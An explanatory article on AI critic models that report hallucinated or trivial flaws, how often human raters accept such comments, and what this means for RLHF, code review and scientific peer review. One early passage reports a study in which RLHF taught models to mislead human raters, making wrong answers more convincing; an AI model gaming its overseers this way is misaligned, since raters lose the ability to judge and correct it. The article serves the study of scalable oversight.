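# Hallucinated and nitpicking AI critiques and how often raters accept them

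## AI critics and the people who judge with their help

A critic model is a language model that points out flaws in an answer, usually one written by another AI system. Its full text about one answer is a critique, which usually contains several comments. Each comment claims one flaw, often alongside a quotation of the passage at fault. AI companies first built critic models to help raters, the people they pay to judge AI answers. Software teams and scientific conferences now use similar systems to review code and papers. Some of the flaws that critic models report do not exist, and others are too trivial to matter. How much harm these comments do depends largely on whether readers believe them.

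### How human ratings train a model

Companies train chat assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or rank several of the assistant's answers to the same question, and the company uses these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate a new answer. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. A limited number of human judgments can therefore guide training on far more answers than people could read. As McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, RLHF takes advantage of the fact that people usually judge an answer faster and more easily than they write an ideal one.

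The reward model learns what raters approve of, which matches what is correct only as long as the raters can tell the difference. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if raters do not check carefully, a model might learn to give answers that look good to them but have systematic flaws. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, under a standard training setup and without anyone intending it. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more correct, and the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about reading passages and by 18.3% on programming tasks.

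### Why raters miss flaws

Raters also miss flaws when they have more than ten minutes. McAleese and colleagues hired contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT and had them review code. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. They could run the code and look things up, but they still overlooked many bugs that other contractors had planted. The researchers gave three reasons, in order of importance: the contractors wrote short reviews with few comments, they often did not know the particular code libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot.

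Human raters also make many mistakes when fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 online workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The workers did their own web research and matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among several workers raised this to 80.6%, and an AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. The reference labels came from other, higher-quality human raters, so people can do the task, but the workers fell short in the time they spent on it. They improved with practice, reaching 82.7% without assistance in a later round. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that on harder material, even specialists struggle to verify AI solutions.

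### What a critic model adds

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. One of the simpler proposals is a critic model, which gives the rater a list of suspected flaws along with the answer. The rater can go straight to those flaws instead of searching the whole answer, but still decides the rating.

Much of the evidence about false comments comes from two OpenAI projects, both of which used models that are now several generations old. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticize summaries of stories and articles. People who saw these criticisms while looking for flaws in the summaries reported about 50% more flaws. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more planted bugs than human contractors did, but its critiques contained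 invented or trivial problems much more often than theirs.

AI reviewers have since moved into everyday work. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's reviewer checks every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside. Trębacz and colleagues considered CriticGPT unsuitable for this job. It worked on short snippets, while the newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs. Anthropic runs a similar system on nearly all of its own pull requests. According to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 54% of them receive substantive comments, up from 16% before.

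People who receive AI critiques are often short of time. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure may be too high. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and those who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This may be partly because someone still has to read the comments and decide which ones to believe.

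Scientific peer review has also begun to use AI critics. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence attached one clearly labeled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, for under a dollar per paper. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) surveyed the participants, who rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria but thought the AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in which 45 scientists graded 2,960 criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The best AI reviewer scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, against 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but the AI reviewers raised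 more incorrect criticisms than that human did.

Two papers from October 2026 differ on how good AI reviewers now are. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 papers published in leading journals. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the 800 reviews. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each paper, the models caught it between 17.0% and 60.5% of the time. A published paper can still deserve major revision, so the harsh verdicts are not necessarily false alarms. But on the same papers, one model gave such a verdict in 17.5% of its reviews and another in all of them, so at least one of them must be wrong on some papers.

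### The assumption, and the case that tests it

Critic models rest on an assumption stated by Saunders and colleagues, that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs." One of their test tasks illustrates this. The model receives a logical formula made of many clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables with "or", and has to find values that make every clause true. Finding such values can take a long search, but a critic can show that a proposed answer is wrong by naming one false clause, which anyone can confirm by checking the values of its three variables. A mistaken comment is just as easy to expose, because the clause it names is true.

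On real work, raters can often confirm a correct comment more easily than they can rule out a false one. If a comment correctly says that a function crashes when it receives an empty list, the rater can try an empty list and see the crash. Anthropic describes one real bug of this sort, a one-line change that would have broken a login system, as "easy to read past in the diff but obvious once pointed out" (a diff is the list of changed lines). But if a comment wrongly says that the code will fail under heavy load, the rater has to work out that no load would cause a failure, which may take more knowledge than writing the comment did. A rater who missed real bugs because they didn't know a code library has the same difficulty when a comment misdescribes that library. McAleese and colleagues worried that contractors would struggle to validate comments that make obscure claims. This was one reason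 they planted bugs, which gave raters at least one certain flaw to compare a critique against.

Direct tests of the assumption are mostly favorable, but they provide little evidence about false comments. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave 32 people multiple-choice questions from five kinds of exam. Some answered from scratch, others compared two people's answers, and others compared two critiques of those answers. Accuracy rose at each step on all five exams, going from 66% to 83% to 91% in mathematics. Part of the gain came from pooling several people's work. Judging critiques was still four points more accurate than a majority vote of equal total effort in mathematics, but the two were level on an English reading exam. Nobody planted false critiques, and the judges always had two critiques to compare, unlike a rater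 with one critic model.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) tests a related claim, that criticizing an answer is easier than producing one. Eight models judged answers, and a much stronger model agreed with their verdicts in 88% to 96% of cases, even though the models' own answers were correct anywhere from 16% to 99% of the time. This result is about writing critiques and doesn't show how well a reader can check them. In an experiment by Trębacz and colleagues, an AI reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code. Extra computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced its false alarms. That system therefore needed less computation to find real bugs than to rule out false ones, and a human rater who has to rule out false ones may face the same imbalance.

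### Four things that can happen to a comment

A reader can accept or reject a comment whether it is right or wrong about the flaw. Accepting it can mean keeping it in a review, lowering a rating because of it, or changing the work to address it.

| | Reader accepts the comment | Reader rejects the comment |
|---|---|---|
| **The flaw is real** | The rating falls for a good reason, or the author fixes the work. The cost is the time spent checking. | The flaw stays. In training, a bad answer earns a good rating although the critic had found the problem. |
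| **The flaw is not real** | A sound answer loses marks, or the author changes something that was right. In training, the model learns to avoid correct behavior. | The work stays as it was. The cost is the time spent checking, and some of the reader's trust in the next comment. |

The lower left cell, where readers accept a false comment, is the worrying one, partly because those readers do not know they have made a mistake. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but this counts only the errors that engineers noticed and marked. Saunders and colleagues saw the same problem in their own results. When people with AI help report more flaws, some of the increase may consist of invalid comments that they accepted by mistake, and it takes an independent check to find out how many.

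Many scattered rater mistakes cancel out across a large set of ratings, but if a critic model repeatedly makes the same false complaint and raters accept it, the reward model can learn the complaint as if it were a human preference. McAleese and colleagues gave this as a reason why catching more bugs might not lead to a better assistant, because critics may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones.

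A false comment sometimes leads to the right rating. For example, a critic may miss a serious error in an answer but report another that isn't there, and the rater marks the answer down for the nonexistent error. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of oversight methods check only whether judges reach the correct verdict, and far fewer check whether they found the true flaw. A study that checks only the verdict would count this case as a success.

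A false comment does much less harm when raters reject it than when they accept it, but the harm adds up. Saunders and colleagues noted that too many invalid critiques would waste raters' time, and Trębacz and colleagues expect people to bypass a noisy reviewer, which would leave its correct comments unread too.

### Precision, recall and over-reliance

Suppose a program contains four bugs, and a critic model writes five comments on it. Three comments describe real bugs, and two describe bugs that do not exist.

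Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. If an AI critic reports five flaws in a program and three are real, its precision is 60%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reported, so if the program has four real bugs, the critic's recall is 75%. False comments lower precision and missed bugs lower recall, so a critic can do well on one and badly on the other. Nitpicks, which are real flaws too trivial to matter, make the count less certain. If one of the three real bugs is only a clumsy variable name, a strict count excludes it and precision falls to 40%.

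A rater goes through the five comments and accepts the three real ones and one of the two false ones. The rater has accepted half of the false comments, and a quarter of the four accepted comments are false. The first number measures how well the rater resists false comments, while the second also depends on how many false comments the critic wrote.

Over-reliance means following the AI's judgment when it is wrong. Measuring it requires a comparison with raters who had no AI help, since some of them will make the same mistake. Suppose a critique falsely claims that a loop stops one item too early. If four of ten raters who see the critique mark the loop as a bug, and one of ten who see only the code does the same, the critique accounts for the difference of three raters in ten. Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance this way, using the cases where the AI was wrong. They also tracked under-reliance,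 in which the rater gets the answer wrong although the AI had it right.

Over-reliance can also cause a rater to miss the fourth bug, which the critic never mentioned. A rater who trusts the critic may stop looking after dealing with its five comments. Trębacz and colleagues, whose system reviews code that people then ship, call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

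## What counts as a hallucinated flaw and what counts as a nitpick

Any count of false comments depends on the definition of "false". Readers can sort comments by asking, in order, whether the flaw exists, whether it matters, and whether the comment gives enough support for a reader to see that it is right.

### Three questions in order

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a small Python function that should make a list of n separate lists. A contractor plants a bug in it, so that the result is one list repeated n times, and editing any copy changes them all. A comment that points this out identifies a real and serious flaw. Another comment in the illustration calls the function's name, n_lists, "not very descriptive". That may be true, but a better name would not make the function work, so the comment is a nitpick. If a critic claimed that the function crashes when n is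 zero, that flaw would be hallucinated, because Python returns an empty list.

A hallucinated flaw therefore fails the first question, and a nitpick passes the first and fails the second. Comments of either kind are spurious.

Kim and colleagues had scientists grade criticisms of research papers in three steps. The scientists first judged whether the main point was correct, meaning that the issue exists in the paper and is not a misreading, and whether the reviewer had stated it clearly. They then rated each correct criticism as significant if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, marginally significant if it concerned something like a typo or a point of style, and insignificant if it would be better left out of the review. They judged whether the evidence was sufficient only for criticisms that were at least marginally significant. A criticism therefore cannot be both hallucinated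 and a nitpick, and a good supporting quotation earns no credit if the flaw doesn't exist.

A true comment can still fail the third question. Saunders and colleagues trained a critic model that wrote of one summary, "The answer misrepresents the text," and of another, "The response contains inaccurate information." Neither comment identifies the mistake, so a rater who wants to know whether it is hallucinated has to search the whole summary for errors. The human raters marked both comments as unhelpful, which could mean that they found no error or that they had no use for a comment that didn't name one.

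### Comments that are harder to place

Some comments exaggerate the consequences of a real fault. If a critic calls a badly named variable a security risk, one rater may call the comment a nitpick because the name is bad, and another may call it hallucinated because there is no risk. Judging the fault first and treating the exaggeration as a separate error is clearer. An author who believes the comment will fix a real fault too urgently, which usually does less harm than changing correct code.

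Other comments describe the work accurately but misread what it is for. In one of CriticGPT's published samples, the task is to encrypt "a given string", and the critic objects that the code does not handle a message that isn't a string. This is true, but the task never called for it. The flaw is hallucinated, because something is a flaw only if the work needed to do otherwise. It is harder to catch than an invented crash, since checking the code seems to confirm it. Developers surveyed by Murphy-Hill described the same problem at work, with 32% reporting incorrect AI feedback because the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% because it lacked code or documentation outside the pull request.

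No fact can settle whether a critique about taste is correct. One summary described two layers of tension in a story. Saunders and colleagues' critic responded, "The story has only one layer of tension," and a rater marked this as helpful, though another careful reader could count two. If a preference like this makes no difference to the judgment, it is a nitpick, but it is not hallucinated because the critic has not misstated a fact.

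A critique may also make a true comment but miss a much worse problem. The comment is not spurious, but the critique is not comprehensive. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 174 past changes to open-source software, each known to have introduced a bug. AI judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

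### How the rating forms differ

McAleese and colleagues showed contractors four critiques of the same code side by side, without saying who or what had written each one. The contractors rated every critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it had "≥ 1 NITPICK" and whether it had "≥ 1 FAKE PROBLEM", the form's name for a hallucinated bug. On both scales 1 meant no, 4 meant "I'm unsure" and 7 meant yes. These ratings therefore measure how confident the contractor was that a critique had at least one such comment, not how many it had.

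Raters also judged whether the critique found the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, how concise it was, and how good it was relative to the other three. Separate scales help show why a rater preferred one critique to another, which a single overall score would hide. For example, McAleese and colleagues describe a choice between a critique that reports a serious bug along with a false claim and one that contains only two minor quibbles.

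Because contractors scored whole critiques, a critique's length affects its score. Suppose each comment has a 10% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others. A critique with one comment then has a 10% chance of containing a fake problem. For a critique with four comments, about CriticGPT's average in its main configuration, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The longer critique looks more than three times worse even though its individual comments are just as reliable. Converting the percentage of critiques with a fake problem into the share of comments that are false therefore requires knowing how many comments each critique contained and how the false ones clustered.

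In the 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues use "critique" to mean a single comment. They showed a rater 8 to 16 critiques for each answer, and the rater marked each one as helpful if it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. They sometimes also asked whether it was "clearly helpful", meaning unambiguously helpful and not nit-picky, so a nitpick can be helpful without being clearly helpful. An unhelpful critique may be false, too vague or not worth making, and the label does not distinguish these. Raters sometimes also rated severity as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one before.

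A correct but trivial spelling correction counts in a critic's favor under the 2022 "helpful" label and against it on CriticGPT's nitpick scale. Pereira and colleagues also count it in the critic's favor. Their judges label a comment as a bug hit if it identifies the known bug, as a valid suggestion if it offers other constructive feedback, including on style, and as noise otherwise.

| | What raters score | Does the flaw exist? | Does it matter? | Is it supported? |
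|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Whole critique | "Fake problem", 1 to 7 | "Nitpick", 1 to 7 | No question |
| Saunders and colleagues | Single comment | Part of "helpful" | "Clearly helpful"; four levels of severity | No question |
| Kim and colleagues | Single criticism | Correct or not | Three levels of significance | Sufficient or not |
| Pereira and colleagues | Single comment | Noise if not | Style counts as useful | No question |

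### Trying the definitions on published samples

Several of CriticGPT's published samples use tasks from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which tested how securely people program with and without AI help. One task is to write a function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4's answer converts the path to its absolute form and checks that it starts with "/safedir". According to CriticGPT's critique, users could get around this check with symlinks or similarly named directories.

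Both objections are right, and the flaw matters. The path "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" starts with "/safedir" but lies in a different directory. A symlink is a file that redirects to another location, so one placed inside "/safedir" can lead out of it. Converting a path to absolute form does not show where the link leads. Perry and colleagues graded a solution as only partially secure if it blocked symlinks or ".." (which moves up a directory) but not both. The proposed fix, a Python function that compares whole directory names, would block the similarly named directory but not the symlink.

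CriticGPT also complained that the function opens files only for reading, which "ignores potential use-cases needing write or other file accesses". The task description doesn't include writing to files, so this complaint misreads the intention and is at best a suggestion for a different function. CriticGPT then warned against opening files "without a specific mode", which is a false statement about the code, because the code specifies read-only mode, the safest one.

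A third comment concerns error handling. When something unexpected goes wrong, the function prints a message and returns nothing. According to CriticGPT, the message might expose sensitive information, and catching every kind of error this way "can also lead to undefined behavior or security risks". The second point has some basis, since a calling program cannot tell a missing file from any other failure. But the behavior is well defined, because the function returns nothing. How much a revealing error message matters depends on who can see the program's output, which the task does not specify. McAleese and colleagues write that CriticGPT found a security vulnerability here but overstated the severity of other issues. Overstatement is a better description of the error-handling comment than of the one about read mode, which partly fails the first question.

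The second sample is an answer by one of Perry and colleagues' participants, who had to encrypt and decrypt a string. According to the published caption, at least one of CriticGPT's comments on it is a hallucinated bug, but the caption doesn't identify which. Two of the comments are substantive, and the documentation of the encryption library, PyCryptodome, helps to check both.

One comment correctly says that the code ignores the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect whether someone has altered the message. The answer encrypts the message with a method called EAX but throws away the tag it creates. According to PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers*, the sender must deliver the tag with the encrypted text when using this kind of method, and the library has a function that decrypts and checks the tag in one step. Perry and colleagues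 grade unauthenticated encryption as partially secure and describe a participant who made this mistake by following an AI assistant.

The other comment says that the code should import the library under the name Cryptodome, which it calls the "preferred namespace", because the name Crypto could collide with an outdated library called PyCrypto. PyCryptodome's *Installation* supports part of this. The library comes in two packages, one named Crypto in code and the other Cryptodome. The first interferes with PyCrypto if both are installed, and the page recommends it only when the whole application runs in its own isolated environment. But the page does not call either name preferred in general. Because the names belong to different packages, a programmer who believed the comment and changed only the import line would break a working program unless the other package was also installed.

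By elimination, the namespace comment is probably the one that McAleese and colleagues considered hallucinated. Based on the documentation, though, it seems to describe a real but conditional risk that matters little in a short exercise, and to add a false detail. A rater could defend marking it as a nitpick, a fake problem or both.

The 2022 samples are simpler. One summary calls property rights and religious freedom "foremost principals". The critic model made five comments on this word. In three, it suggested changing the word to "principles", and raters marked these as helpful. In the other two, it suggested adding an "l" and adding an "a", and raters marked these as unhelpful. Those two identify a word that is wrong but misdescribe the error, so a rater who checks only whether the passage contains an error would accept them. The three correct comments are clear nitpicks, since the summary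 is easy to understand either way, but they still count toward the critic's helpfulness.

Other comments in the same set are plainly hallucinated. The critic wrote of two one-sentence answers that each "could be clearer in its pronoun use", but neither answer contains a pronoun. Raters rejected both comments. Their labels were not always consistent, though. On a summary of a story, a rater labeled "The answer could mention the Transitioners" helpful and "The answer should mention the Transitioners" unhelpful. The rater may have accepted the first as a suggestion and rejected the second as a demand, or may have just changed their mind.

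### How far raters agree

McAleese and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Raters agreed significantly more on whether a critique caught the known bug than on whether it contained a nitpick, contained a hallucinated problem or was comprehensive. They had a written description of the known bug to compare the critique against, but to decide whether a critique contained a hallucinated problem, they had to verify every comment in it. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, especially on ordinary ChatGPT code for which nobody had described a bug in advance. Saunders and colleagues found that raters agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques of answers, no more than when comparing the answers.

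The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study seem to have done better on the first question. Two of them independently rated 908 criticisms and agreed on correctness for 85.8%, compared with 59.9% for the three levels of significance and 88.0% for evidence. But most criticisms were correct, so two raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.28 for correctness. The researchers prefer a measure better suited to such lopsided data, which gave 0.82.

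Of the 908 criticisms, 743 were then rated for significance. If those are the ones both scientists called correct, an assumption that reproduces the reported kappa, then the two disagreed about 129 of the rest and both rejected only 36. So when at least one scientist thought a criticism was wrong, the other agreed only 22% of the time. The high overall agreement mostly reflects criticisms that both scientists accepted.

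Other studies also find that raters have trouble agreeing on factual errors. In *TADDLE* (2026), a study of deficient AI-written peer reviews, two people labeled each of 90 reviews. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for missing evidence, which is visible on the page, and 0.38 for factual error. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, three expert developers sorted 60 code review comments, with pairwise agreement between 0.48 and 0.75.

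Raters can agree more when they first settle what they are looking for. Perry and colleagues examined all their participants' programs, listed the mistakes and ranked them by severity before two raters graded each solution. Kappa for security ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. The raters graded programs rather than critiques, but a similar list of known flaws and known non-flaws would give raters of critiques something to check against.

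### What disagreement does to measured rates

Random rater errors tend to make critics look more alike. Suppose that raters notice 70% of the critiques that contain a fake problem and wrongly see one in 10% of the critiques that don't. If 10% of a critic's critiques contain a fake problem, raters will report 0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 16%. If 40% of another critic's critiques do, raters will report 34%. The gap between the two critics shrinks from 30 points to 18. In general, if raters flag a share s of bad critiques and a share f of clean ones, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f.

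Anyone who knows s and f can recover the true rate by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing the result by s − f. Kim and colleagues used this correction for an AI judge that decided whether two criticisms made the same point, and they estimated its error rates from 164 hand-labeled pairs. Doing the same for hallucinated flaws would require a set of critiques whose correct labels are known. Such a set is hard to build because experts disagree, and it is even harder to build for nitpicks.

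The correction also assumes that raters' errors do not depend on the comment's content. If a critic invents a fault in a code library that none of the raters know, they may all accept it, and the hallucinated flaw is then counted as real despite perfect agreement. Measured hallucination rates are therefore most likely to miss convincing hallucinations. Raters also make the opposite error, calling an obscure but correct comment fake because they cannot follow it.

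AI judges also differ in how readily they call a comment useful. Pereira and colleagues had three of them score the same comments from nine code review systems. GPT-5.4 rated the largest share of comments useful for all nine systems, and DeepSeek V4 Flash the smallest. The judges agreed much more on which of two systems scored higher than on either system's score, so Pereira and colleagues advise comparing systems only under the same judge. The same caution applies to human raters, since a difference between two critics rated by the same contractors is more informative than either critic's percentage.

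### Whether a nitpick depends on the rater's purpose

Once the task is fixed, whether a claimed flaw is real, such as a path check that can be bypassed, does not depend on who is asking. Whether a real flaw is a nitpick depends on what the reader has to decide. A misused "principals" is trivial to someone checking whether a summary is accurate, but a proofreader would want to know about it.

One definition calls a comment a nitpick if a fully informed rater would give the same judgment with or without it. For a critic that helps raters score answers, this bases the definition on the judgment that enters the training data. But the test has awkward results. When two summaries are otherwise equal, a spelling mistake decides between them, so pointing it out is not a nitpick. Pointing out a second serious error in an answer that already gets the lowest score does count as one, because the score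 stays the same. The second problem goes away if the rater imagines the flaw in an otherwise sound answer. The first remains, because very small differences do matter in a close comparison.

Whether a criticism is a nitpick also depends on the rating scale. Saunders and colleagues reserved 7 out of 7 for a perfect answer and required at least one criticism for any lower rating. A single spelling mistake can keep an answer from getting a 7 on that scale, but it wouldn't make an answer fail on a pass-or-fail scale. Small flaws can also add up. A rater might overlook one clumsy name in a program but reasonably mark down a program that has thirty.

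Ranking flaws by their consequences, such as whether a program fails or leaks data, would reduce this dependence but not remove it, since someone still has to decide which consequences count. Pereira and colleagues built their benchmark from bugs that cause system faults because people can verify those, and they leave matters of style to other tools or human judgment. That suits a team shipping software, but it would be a poor rule for judging essays. Even people judging for the same purpose can disagree. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study were all judging whether a criticism would improve a paper, and they still disagreed about how significant two in five of the criticisms were.

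Some developers in Murphy-Hill's survey write the purpose down for the AI reviewer, telling it which concerns to look for and giving it instructions specific to their application. The comment about error messages in the "/safedir" function would be a nitpick for a team writing a script for its own use, but a fair warning for a team whose users can see the output.

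## How often critic models report false flaws, and why

The most detailed recent figures come from scientific peer review, where experts graded AI criticisms individually and judged about 15% of those from three leading models of late 2025 to be incorrect.

### Error rates in reviews of scientific papers

Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals that had public reviewer reports and a public copy of the manuscript from before review, so that AI and human reviewers could judge the same text. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the pre-review manuscripts. The models could read the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the final paper or its reviews. Kim and colleagues told the models to make at most five criticisms, all significant, and allowed them to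 submit an empty review.

Scientists from each paper's subfield then spent a total of 469 hours grading every criticism, human or AI. After grading the criticisms of a paper, they named its best and worst human reviewer. The shares below are calculated from the published counts of their judgments, so a criticism that two scientists graded counts twice.

| Reviewer | Judgments | Incorrect | Correct but not significant | Spurious (either) |
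|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 1,139 | 6.4% | 14.6% | 21.0% |
| Worst human reviewer | 833 | 14.0% | 27.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 13.1% | 6.8% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 15.4% | 7.4% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 17.4% | 5.7% | 23.0% |

The AI reviewers were wrong two to three times as often as the best human reviewer but raised far fewer trivial points, so the total share of spurious criticisms was about the same. An author who believes the false claims is still worse off with an AI review. The AI reviewers were correct about as often as the worst human reviewer. They did slightly better when Kim and colleagues gave each paper equal weight, but the difference was not statistically significant.

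The scientists marked a criticism as incorrect if it was unclear or if they had even a slight doubt about any part of it, so some "incorrect" criticisms described a real problem in a muddled or exaggerated way. The AI reviewers' share of trivial criticisms was low partly because they could raise only five points and were told to focus on significant issues, while human reviewers had no limit and raised 8.8 points each on average. Choosing the best human reviewer after the grading made that benchmark harder to beat.

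About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. These were correct 81.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for those a human had also raised, a difference that could be due to chance. The lack of a matching human criticism is therefore not enough reason for an author to dismiss an AI criticism.

For newer models, the study has only grades from an AI judge, which decides whether each criticism is correct, significant and well supported. The judge passed 93.8% of GPT-5.4's criticisms, 71.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 59.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. It seems to be lenient, since it passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists passed only 60.0%.

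### What the scientists complained about

The scientists could add comments, and 260 of these described a weakness of the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted them into 16 kinds, five of which made up almost three quarters of the total:

- ignoring what is normal in the field (54 comments)
- harsh, unrealistic or out-of-scope demands (46)
- claiming that something is missing when the paper contains it (37)
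- repeating the other AI reviewers' points (28)
- vague or long-winded criticism (24)

In one review, GPT-5.2 treated normal practice as a fault. It complained that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because research groups at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it. In another review, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated a flaw. It objected that a paper on future air pollution in China did not correct for a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes a calibration procedure for that bias, including an equation.

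According to Kim and colleagues, most of the incorrect criticisms came from ignorance of the subfield's conventions, losing track of long documents, and an overly critical stance that inflates minor issues. When a critic presents a minor issue as a major one, a scientist who disagrees may mark the whole criticism as incorrect. Some of the criticisms marked incorrect are therefore probably closer to exaggerated nitpicks than to inventions, and the share of trivial criticisms in the table could be low partly for this reason.

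### Whether critics invent serious flaws

In the benchmark *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five automated reviewing systems on 600 machine learning papers. They estimate that about 3.6% of the flaws reported by one system, Reviewer2, were hallucinated, and about 16.2% of those reported by another, CycleReviewer. They found that every hallucinated flaw was minor, and that neither the systems nor the human reviewers invented a critical flaw such as a broken proof.

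The AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made these decisions. It extracted the flaws from each review, compared them with the paper, discarded those it considered invalid and sorted the rest into critical and minor. The main description of the method covers severity only for flaws the model judged valid, so it is unclear how it would rate the severity of a nonexistent flaw. If the model accepts a false claim that a proof is broken, it counts a real critical flaw. If it finds that the proof is fine, it may call the complaint minor for that reason. Neither outcome would add to the count of hallucinated critical flaws.

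Phan and colleagues had 15 senior researchers repeat the judgments on 25 papers. The researchers agreed with the AI judge on whether a flaw was valid 78.2% of the time. The judge's F1 score for valid flaws, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.880. Both figures can be correct only if the researchers and the judge almost never agreed that a particular flaw was invalid. The check therefore provides very little evidence about how well the judge recognizes hallucinated flaws. The researchers' and the judge's severity ratings were always within one level of each other, but this was guaranteed because the scale had only two levels.

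Critic models sometimes invent serious flaws. The false objection to the air pollution paper, for example, would have been serious if true. Neither study gives a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

### Critics that have to find something

A critic that must always criticize will say something false or trivial about a sound answer. The training data for Saunders and colleagues' 2022 critic model included criticisms only of answers that a person had judged to be flawed, and they write that they "force" the model to criticize even perfect answers. Raters could find nothing to criticize in more than 30% of the answers from the most capable models, so a forced criticism of one of those answers could be right only if the rater had missed a flaw.

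The same model could estimate how likely an answer was to contain a flaw, and Saunders and colleagues suggest using this estimate to decide whether to ask for a criticism. In their main experiment with raters, though, the model wrote eight criticisms for each answer.

Later critics can report no flaws, but they seldom do. Every AI review in Kim and colleagues' study made at least two criticisms, and the average was 4.2 out of a possible five. The manuscripts had not yet been peer reviewed, so most may have deserved at least two. Still, allowing a model to report no flaws may have little effect if its training rewarded it for finding them. CriticGPT also uses a search procedure, covered in the next section, that makes the model start new comments when it would otherwise have stopped.

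### Training on flawed answers

CriticGPT's training data came largely from answers with known bugs. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT answers containing Python code and paid contractors to insert subtle bugs, a step they call tampering. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but found it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot.

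The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the edited code, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT through reinforcement learning. CriticGPT started from the same model that ChatGPT was trained from. The researchers collected data over several months, using many versions of the models.

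McAleese and colleagues say that the large majority of their training data came from tampering, but the text lengths they publish suggest a more even split. Dividing the total length of the questions by their average length gives about 7,300 tampered examples and 5,700 unmodified ones, and some of the unmodified answers must also have had bugs. Either way, more than half of the answers contained a bug. The researchers had a good reason to include so many, since many ordinary answers have no severe flaws and so teach a critic little about finding them.

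The same critic will raise a larger share of false flags when fewer of the answers it reviews are flawed. Suppose it flags 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. If 50 of 100 answers are flawed, it flags 40 flawed answers and 10 sound ones, so 80% of its flags are right. If only 5 of 100 are flawed, it flags 4 flawed answers and 19 sound ones, so about 17% of its flags are right.

In general, if a share p of the answers is flawed, the share of this critic's flags that are right is

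0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)).

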